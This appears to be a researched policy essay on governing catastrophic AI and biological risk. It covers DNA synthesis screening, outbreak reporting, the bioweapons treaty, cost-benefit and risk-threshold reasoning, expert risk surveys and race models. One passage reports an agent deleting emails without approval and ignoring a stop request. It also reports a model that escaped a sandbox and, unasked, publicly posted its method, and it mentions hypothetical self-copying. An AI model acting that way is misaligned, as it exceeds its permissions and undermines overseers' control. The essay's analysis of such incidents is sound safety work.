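On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, 15 months after the deadline in the executive order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how the policy will work. Federally funded buyers must use certified suppliers, who must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) and keep records for eight years. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory may run only jobs that an approved screener has authorised. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software and try to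 trick it. Previously, the government relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied, as the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains.

The US rules on synthetic DNA have several gaps. Esvelt pointed out that someone could buy many pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University added that the rules leave out the many DNA printers already in use. NIST has to do much of the work quickly, with no guarantee of enough money. The policy also doesn't cover private buyers, so a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening.

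Partial coverage helps less than it may seem to. The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, as Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, explain. Suppose exactly 80% did, and a criminal tried five suppliers at random. The chance that at least one of them did not screen would be:

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

The reporting rules in the new policy matter so much because the criminal would be much less likely to succeed if the suppliers that refused the order told the police. AI companies have the same problem with users who split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts and spread them over several accounts or several companies' models. No single company sees the whole plan unless the companies share information.

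DNA screening also protects against AI directly, because it still works after a model has given dangerous advice. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and DNA manufacturers in signing a letter that asked Congress to make screening compulsory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Both chambers have bills that would do so, but neither is law. If Congress made screening compulsory, suppliers abroad might comply too so that they could keep selling to Americans. Hopkins thinks this effect could achieve more than diplomacy (*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, 2026).

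### The duty to report an outbreak

The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, govern what happens once people start falling ill. A government that learns of an unusual outbreak has 48 hours to assess it by asking four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread abroad?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

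If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours. It must report a few diseases, such as smallpox and new types of human flu, whatever the answers.

This procedure would suit AI well because nobody has to calculate a probability first, and a law on reporting AI incidents could use a similar short list. WHO may also act on news reports or a doctor's warning and ask the government to confirm them, so a country cannot prevent scrutiny of an outbreak just by staying silent. AI law would need the same provision, because outside researchers and cloud companies sometimes notice a problem before the developer admits to it.

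Countries have a reason to hide outbreaks, because other countries often punish those that report them and WHO cannot punish those that don't. South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and within days dozens of governments had restricted travel from southern Africa. An AI company that reports a near miss could likewise lose customers to a rival that does not report its own.

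For early warning to work, someone also has to act on it. Guinea reported Ebola in March 2014, but WHO did not declare an international emergency until August, after more than 900 people had died. The Regulations require every country to be able to detect and respond to outbreaks, but by the 2014 deadline only 64 countries, about a third, had told WHO that they met the standard. These were the countries' own assessments, so the true number may have been lower.

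### An agreement that has not started

COVID-19 prompted governments to negotiate another treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it does not yet bind any country. Countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them.

Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples abroad because foreign companies were using them to develop vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Under the WHO Pandemic Agreement, participating manufacturers would make about 20% of their pandemic vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO, at least half of that as a donation. Developing countries want binding contracts to guarantee this (Cullinan 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). African governments have also proposed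 keeping samples and data in their own countries or regions and giving manufacturers access only after they sign a contract (Cullinan 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that in September 2026 negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that a Brazilian co-chair saw considerable progress by mid-November. Member states now aim to finish the PABS annex in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Sixty countries must then ratify the Pandemic Agreement before it takes effect. The United States left the talks in January 2025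 and left WHO a year later.

Governments that host no frontier developer could make a similar demand about AI. They might ask for a say over the models and cheap access to them in return for reporting incidents or accepting limits on chips.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Nearly 190 countries belong to it, but it has no inspectors to check that they comply. A country that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

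The negotiators left inspections out partly because the Soviet Union opposed them and partly because many governments considered germs poor weapons. The third reason was technical. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same tanks and microbes, and an inspector would learn very little from even perfect records of a factory's microbe stocks, because microbes multiply so quickly. In ideal conditions, one bacterium that divides every half-hour has about 280 trillion descendants after a day.

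The Soviet Union signed the Convention, which had no inspections, and then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Governments tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and of American defence research. Iraq's case gives their argument some support. United Nations inspectors had extraordinary powers there after the 1991 war, but still took four years to get Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons. Even so, a treaty without inspectors probably would not have produced that admission.

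The Convention has very few staff and little money. Toby Ord noted in *The Precipice* (2020) that it had four employees and an annual budget of about $1.4 million, less than that of a typical McDonald's restaurant. The organisation that inspects for chemical weapons employs about 500 people. A working group is now considering verification and six other subjects before a review conference in 2027. The group had five days of negotiation left to finish its report after its August session, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

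AI falls between plutonium and germs in how easy it is to inspect. Inspectors could count chips, but once many people have copies of a model's weights, they would face the same difficulties that caused negotiations over biological inspections to fail.

### Defences built beforehand

When prevention fails, the outcome depends on how much people prepared. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, because scientists had already spent years on the technology and on related viruses. Testing and manufacturing still took most of the year.

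When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in encryption, a replacement already existed, because NIST had published standards in 2024 that were designed to resist quantum computers. NIST did not need to predict which AI model would find the flaw, or when. But the standards help only the organisations that install them, and a hospital with old equipment may take years to do so.

Governments tend to spend too little on preparing for pandemics. In 2022 WHO and the World Bank estimated that preparation needed an extra $10.5 billion a year in international funding. The Pandemic Fund, set up that year to help fill the gap, awarded about $885 million in its first two rounds of grants, in 2023 and 2024, or roughly 4% of the estimated need over two years. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth almost $500 million.

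## How much precaution is in proportion to the risk?

A safety rule for AI costs money and may delay something useful, so a government needs a way to judge whether the rule is worth having. Economists usually compare a rule's cost with the harm it is likely to prevent. Regulators of dangerous industries more often decide how much risk they will accept and require whatever safeguards bring the risk below that level. Some economists and legal scholars favour more precaution when the worst outcome is a catastrophe. These approaches can lead to very different safeguards for the same risk.

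### Comparing cost with expected loss

A measure passes the economists' test if:

cut in probability × loss > cost

To put a price on deaths, American agencies use the value of a statistical life, about $10 million, which is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to escape a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, cutting a person's risk of death by one percentage point, say from 3% to 2%, is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to that person. That is more than a year of American GDP per person, which is around $85,000.

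| Cut in the risk of death | Worth to each person | Share of one year's GDP per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | $1,000 | 1.2% |
| 0.1 points | $10,000 | 12% |
| 1 point | $100,000 | 118% |
| 10 points | $1 million | 1,176% |

The method doesn't work for the bottom row, because hardly anyone could pay $1 million. Economists infer the $10 million figure from choices about small risks, such as the extra wages people want for dangerous jobs, and it becomes less reliable as the risks get bigger.

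Even small cuts in risk can justify expensive measures. Suppose a law on testing AI models costs $10 billion a year for ten years, or about $300 for each of 340 million Americans. The law breaks even if it cuts their risk of death by 0.003 percentage points, or 1 in 34,000. Nobody can measure an effect that small. The tests might catch a dangerous model, but the law might also push developers towards a country with weaker rules and raise the risk by just as much.

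These sums count only people alive today. Some philosophers would add the trillions of people who might live in the future, which makes almost any sacrifice look worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments cannot base policy on that reasoning and do not need to, because standard cost-benefit analysis already implies they should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

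### Jones's estimate

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) applies cost-benefit reasoning to human extinction. Jones starts from COVID-19, which exposed Americans to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In response, they cut back so much on normal activity that the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so a similar effort might make sense. Jones admits that the analogy is limited, since the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

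In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety. After some years AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The best division satisfies:

safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. Jones uses 0.01 as a cautious guess. If the risk is 1% and the rest of a person's life is worth 180 years of average consumption ($10 million ÷ $56,000), the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

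A fuller version allows for diminishing returns:

remaining risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any safety spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, x is the spending, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the main case δ₀ is 1%, money can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The danger arrives after ten years. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with varied assumptions, including initial risks from 0% to 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP across these runs. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of them and zero in a third, where the risk was low or money did little to reduce it.

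The larger shares of GDP are hard to reconcile with a $10 million value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000, but at that value, cutting a person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000. The model appears to treat ten years of spending as if it were one, so its percentages are probably much too high.

Jones's milder conclusion, that 1% of GDP a year could be worth spending, may still be right. Over ten years this would cost about $8,500 per person, so it would have to cut the risk by 0.085 percentage points to be worthwhile. With the effectiveness that Jones assumes in the main case, it would cut the risk by only about 0.03 points. The first few hundred billion dollars could cut it by much more if they paid for the easiest and most useful safeguards, but nobody has measured how much the spending would reduce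 the risk.

### What experts estimate

The best-known estimate of the probability comes from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. Weinstein-Raun, Brauner, Korzekwa and others (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. One question, which set no deadline, asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that 1,321 researchers answered it. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

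Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey by pointing out that it used four versions of the question, with a median answer of 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. The exact wording therefore mattered little, but every version invited people to think about something like extinction. The survey is also three years old, and AI has changed a lot since.

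More recent surveys give a date and define the harm more precisely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk, over three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of these risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. With practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%, including dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.

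These figures are less alarming than they sound, because the study used a low threshold for a catastrophe. It counted more than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion, and *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, the study's summary, adds intangible harm on a civilisational scale. At $10 million per life, a million deaths amount to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. The experts' answers also look high when combined. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be at least 1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%. The risks overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but the experts may not have checked what their separate answers implied.

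The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) used a much higher bar. In May and June 2026 it asked its panel how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The experts' median answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves:

| Progress in AI by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
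| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Smaller disasters looked much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, said 70%, and the public said 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from AI errors in critical infrastructure.

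Estimates of the risk vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reports that forecasts on the website Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% in March 2026, with AI accounting for about three percentage points. It also reports that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned figures of about 10–25%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who believes it is effectively zero. Field found that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, which may partly explain the disagreement. But people who already worry about AI may also be more likely to study those ideas.

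Forecasters disagree widely about the size of the risk, and discussion has done little to narrow the gap. Hadshar reports that in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and AI experts put it at 12%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried experts started at 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics at 0.12%, and neither side had moved much after long discussions.

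Asking AI systems doesn't settle the matter either. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied much less than the researchers' did. As Kauk says, the models probably echo what people have written, including earlier surveys.

### Are these numbers worth anything?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics. Forecasters of extinction from AI have no record of similar events and no tested theory, so their figures are mostly personal judgement. Even a superforecaster's good record helps little, because it comes from questions about far more ordinary events.

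This is a good reason not to base a law on the difference between 5% and 10%. But a government still has to decide whether to pass the testing law that costs $300 per person. If it rejects the law, it is acting as if the law would cut the risk of death by less than 1 in 34,000, and nobody has firm evidence for that either.

Real incidents could eventually provide better evidence than surveys. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told an AI agent to suggest emails she might delete and to wait for her approval. The agent started deleting emails without her approval and continued after she messaged it from her phone to stop, so she had to run to her computer to halt it. It had lost her original instruction while condensing a long conversation to save space.

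In April Anthropic described a more worrying test of an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview. A researcher told the model to try to break out of a restricted computing environment and send a message. It got onto the internet and sent the message. Then, without being asked, it posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites.

The two incidents show that capable models sometimes do things their users did not ask for, and that written instructions are an unreliable safeguard. Neither shows a model pursuing a long-term plan of its own or surviving a serious attempt to shut it down. Yue's agent failed because it lost information it had been given, and Anthropic's researcher had asked the model to escape.

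Suppose someone gave loss of control a 5% chance before hearing about these incidents, and thinks such incidents are twice as likely in a world heading for loss of control as in a safe one. The odds go from 1:19 to 2:19, so the probability rises to about 9.5%. But agents that make mistakes are common in both worlds, so the incidents are probably less than twice as likely and the probability should rise less. An agent that hid from its operators and copied itself to outside computers without being told to would be much stronger evidence.

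### Starting from a risk tolerance

A regulator can set the highest risk it will accept instead of asking whether each measure is worth its cost. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries do this. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent a safe landing may occur at most once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries, companies whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

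For AI, Koessler and colleagues would start with the accepted level of risk and trace the ways a model could cause the harm. They would then identify the abilities at which the risk would become too high, and the safeguards that would bring it back down. To take invented numbers, suppose ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and a new model would raise that chance to 1%. The expected number of successful attempts would rise from 0.01 to 0.1 a year, an increase of 0.09. If the regulator accepts an increase of only 0.001, the safeguards must prevent about 99% of the added risk, and a filter that stops nine out of ten dangerous requests would fall far short.

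The regulator also has to decide what to compare the model with. If similar models are already on sale, a developer can say that its own adds almost no risk. Every company could make that argument by pointing to the others' models, and Koessler and colleagues warn that each might then behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

The American safety goal for people living near a nuclear reactor works out at about a 1 in 2 million chance per year of prompt death from an accident. To compare AI with that standard, the table spreads the forecasts evenly over the years to 2100. The calculations assume that the catastrophe kills everyone, except in the panel's forecasts, where they assume it kills only 10% of people, the minimum in the panel's definition.

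| Forecast by 2100 | One person's yearly risk of death | Multiple of the nuclear goal |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the 22-person project: 0.12% | 1 in 64,000 | 31 |
| 2026 expert panel, slow progress: 2% | 1 in 37,000 | 54 |
| 2026 expert panel, rapid progress: 10% | 1 in 7,400 | 270 |
| Worried experts in the 22-person project: 20% | 1 in 385 | 5,200 |

Even the sceptics' estimate of the risk would have to be about 30 times lower for AI to meet a nuclear safety standard. People who disagree widely about the danger may therefore still agree that AI would not meet it, unless they think the chance of catastrophe is practically zero, as LeCun does.

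People may not agree that AI should have to meet a risk limit. Koessler and colleagues note that societies accept more risk from activities with greater benefits, and AI could bring far more of them than a power station. Existing limits also vary a lot. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, one British limit for transporting dangerous substances is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion per year.

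A strict limit also tempts companies to produce low estimates, which are easy to defend when so little is known. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a regulator could check the estimates itself, or assign separate steps, such as acquiring a weapon and releasing it, to different assessors. For now, the researchers would use risk estimates to help decide which abilities should trigger safeguards, and base decisions about a particular model mainly on tests of those abilities.

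### Giving extra weight to the worst case

Both approaches need a probability. When there is no good estimate, one response is to prepare for the worst outcome. In its strictest form, the precautionary principle forbids anything that might be dangerous until someone proves it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that this can forbid every option, because doing nothing has dangers too. For example, if a government blocks an AI model that would have helped to stop a pandemic, that decision could also lead to millions of deaths.

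Sunstein still accepts a narrower rule for catastrophes. Under this rule, a government may reasonably choose the option whose worst case is least bad if nobody can assign sensible probabilities, one option has a far worse possible outcome than the others, and avoiding that outcome doesn't require giving up too much.

In *Catastrophe* (2004), the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner kept closer to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. He wanted officials to count tiny chances of extinction instead of rounding them down to zero. One of his examples was a physics experiment that, on a far-fetched theory, could destroy the Earth. If extinction costs $600 trillion and the experiment has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing it each year, the expected cost is $60 million a year, so officials should at least ask whether the experiment is worth that much.

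In a 2009 paper about climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman went further and argued that the expected harm from a catastrophe could be infinite. Suppose the harm doubles each time people's consumption halves. If each further halving is a third as likely as the one before, worse cases add less and less to the expected harm, and the total is finite. If each is three-quarters as likely, worse cases add more and more, and the total is infinite. A society should then pay almost anything to avoid the danger, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis stops being useful.

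William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the infinity comes from assuming that harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the harm from extinction is instead very large but finite, the infinity disappears, and how much precaution is justified again depends on the probability of extinction. Weitzman's argument is still a good warning that an average can hide the outcomes that matter most, but legislators can't use it to decide how much to spend.

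Winter and Bullock raise two other objections to extreme precaution. If democracies restrict AI, authoritarian countries may keep developing it, so restrictions might not make the world safer. And if the possible losses from AI are infinite, the possible gains may be too, since a richer society with better AI might prevent some other catastrophe. These objections are much stronger against a ban on development than against testing or better security for model weights, because those measures would slow useful work much less.

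### Resilience and early preparation

Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), regard society's resilience as the most neglected protection against AI risks. Resilience means being able to absorb an attack or a failure and recover. For example, a hospital that can run for a week without its computers is safer whether or not an attacker uses AI. We can see that this is useful without estimating the chance of an AI disaster.

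The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* recommends measures of this kind over limits on what companies may release, though it acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to pay for them. One argument for this preference is that people adopt AI slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. The institute's essay *AI as Normal Technology* cites a sepsis-detection tool that did well in its developer's checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. If such failures delay adoption by years, society has time to adapt.

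Criminals don't wait for AI tools to pass the kind of trials that hospitals require. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but that AI may still change human life more than any earlier technology. Resilience suits cyberattacks and infrastructure failures, the disasters the 2026 panel most often expected, but it would help much less after a loss of control that left nobody able to organise the recovery.

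Winter and Bullock use the term "radical optionality" for building up the government's ability to act before it imposes heavy rules. They think AI could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years, but that nobody yet knows what such AI will be able to do or which rules would suit it.

Early rules can age badly. For example, the personal computer soon made a 1992 American law on home taping mostly obsolete. One proposal is to begin with reports from developers, protection for whistleblowers, government testing and better-paid experts. A federal reporting rule, proposed but since abandoned, would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

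Winter and Bullock argue that even if a programme had a 95% chance of achieving nothing, the remaining 5% would justify the cost many times over. That reasoning works only if the programme is unlikely to do harm. They account for this by leaving wider emergency powers off their list, because a government could use them against its opponents.

The main weakness of preparation is timing. A well-informed agency can recognise a dangerous model, but if it has no power to stop the release, it must wait for a new law. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may at some point no longer be enough, but by then a legislature might have only weeks to act.

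### What delay would cost

Some precautions delay AI's benefits, which could be large. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, based on a survey of its panel in June and July 2026, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. If a rule delayed that whole improvement by a year, about 1.15 million more people would die by 2050. To prevent as many deaths as the delay caused, the rule would have to cut everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by about 0.014 percentage points.

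Delaying AI would do more harm if AI lengthened lives. The same experts expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. If the ten extra years arrived evenly between now and then, a year's delay would reduce life expectancy by about seven weeks. For someone with 40 years left, that is roughly as bad as a 0.3% chance of dying today, so a year's delay would need to cut the risk by about 0.3 percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone who thinks the total risk is 10% may find that easy to believe, but for the sceptics, who put it at 0.12%, even removing the whole risk would not be worth a year's delay. In earlier work, Jones similarly found that people should accept fairly large risks from AI if it also lowers mortality.

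Some of those benefits don't depend on the most powerful models. Many forecasters doubted that treatments discovered by AI would do much to reduce deaths from the three diseases in the near term, since poverty and weak health systems keep those deaths high. A government could also allow tools for drug discovery while holding back a general model that might help someone make a weapon. Most delayed benefits would still arrive, though too late for the people who die in the meantime, whereas extinction is irreversible.

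The value of a delay also depends on how the time is used. If a developer spends the year fixing a dangerous flaw, the delay may be worth far more than seven weeks of life. If it releases the same model a year later and nobody has used the time to prepare, people have gone without the benefits and are no safer.

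## Why is one company's goodwill not enough?

A developer that holds back a model for a year to fix a dangerous flaw pays for the whole delay, but nearly everyone it protects is outside the company. If the flaw killed a million people at random around the world, a company with 5,000 employees would expect to lose fewer than one employee. At $10 million a life, the deaths would be a $10 trillion loss, almost none of which would appear in the company's accounts. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. A decent executive will care about those people anyway, but still has to defend the spending to investors who could put their money elsewhere.

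Courts can move some of the loss back onto the company by awarding compensation. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that this weakens its reasons to take care. He called it the "judgment proof" problem. Take a company worth $500 billion whose model has a 0.2% chance of causing the $10 trillion disaster, and a $2 billion safeguard that would halve that chance:

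- Gain to society: 0.1% × $10 trillion = $10 billion
- Gain to the company: 0.1% × $500 billion = $0.5 billion

The safeguard is worth five times its price, yet the company would lose $1.5 billion by buying it. Bankruptcy limits the company's losses, much as the legal cap limits a reactor owner's, so the company would have to own at least $2 trillion before the threat of lawsuits made the purchase worthwhile. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants to keep liability law at full strength but doesn't think it is enough alone, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

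Customers could offset the cost of safeguards by paying more for safer models, but they can't tell which models are safer. They can test how well a model writes code in an afternoon, but they can't see how well its developer guards the weights or how the model behaves when nothing indicates that it's being tested. If one company spends $2 billion on safeguards that customers can't see and a rival falsely claims to have done the same, the two look the same from outside, and the rival can charge less.

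A company that slows down may also lose its place to one that doesn't. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic's view that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that the world lacks. Felstead points out that each developer may believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going. Every company can sincerely reason this way at the same time.

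### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this race mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

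A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Teams cause disasters even though none of them wants one.

The simplest case has n teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They all choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. The price is an extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The team stops cutting when the two sides balance:

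s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. The next table shows the chance of disaster for μ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas. At that value, a team that drops every precaution gains as much as the gap between the weakest and the strongest possible team.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
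|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them both make disaster more likely in this race. But extra teams make the race slightly safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that cut corners.

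Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger grows when teams know their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak can only win by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level, which is the chance of avoiding disaster, equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%.

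The percentages mean little, since nobody can measure enmity or how much speed a real company gains by skipping precautions. The model also leaves out regulators, customers and any chance to change course halfway. But it helps explain how well-meaning people can end up in a dangerous race. One reason *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives for not pausing is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Someone who sincerely believes that has high enmity towards those states in the model's sense, even without greed or spite, and will accept more risk to beat them.

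### Two companies and a fine

A smaller example shows what a law could change. Companies A and B compete for $100 billion in profits. If they take equal care, they split the money evenly. If only one rushes, it gets $80 billion and the careful one gets $20 billion. The chance of a disaster is 1% if both are careful, 5% if one rushes and 10% if both do, and a disaster wipes out both companies' profits. These are invented numbers, and they give the following expected profits:

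| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A $49.5 billion, B $49.5 billion | A $19 billion, B $76 billion |
| **A rushes** | A $76 billion, B $19 billion | A $45 billion, B $45 billion |

A earns more by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both rush, and each ends up $4.5 billion worse off than if both had been careful. If a disaster would cost outsiders $10 trillion, their expected loss rises from $100 billion to $1 trillion when both rush. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies in July.

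Now suppose a law imposes a $30 billion fine on any company that rushes. Rushing against a careful rival brings in $46 billion instead of $76 billion, and rushing against a rushing rival brings in $15 billion instead of $45 billion. Being careful then pays better in both cases. Both companies earn more under the law than without it, so an executive can sincerely ask for regulation while still racing today. To have this effect, the fine has to exceed $26.5 billion, or $53 billion if the regulator catches only half of the offenders. A small company couldn't pay that, so a regulator may also need the power to block a release.

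Goodwill can also make A careful whatever B does, if A's executives count every dollar that outsiders lose as seven cents of their own. But the chance of disaster stays at 5% for as long as B rushes. And if A's caution would only let B take its customers and build an equally dangerous system, the risk might be 10% whatever A did. A would then give up about $27 billion by being careful and protect nobody, so well-meaning executives who believed this would rush too.

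### Six weeks and fourteen days

In late 2026 Anthropic voluntarily slowed down a little. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

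*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial". He argued that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The effect on the wider race looks much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so much of the progress isn't lost. The group thinks its figure is slightly too low. It also wants a far longer pause, and its model of AI progress is very uncertain, but even an estimate five times higher would be only about two weeks. The delay is still useful if Anthropic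 spends it protecting the weights better, because its next model will then be harder to steal, whatever its rivals do.

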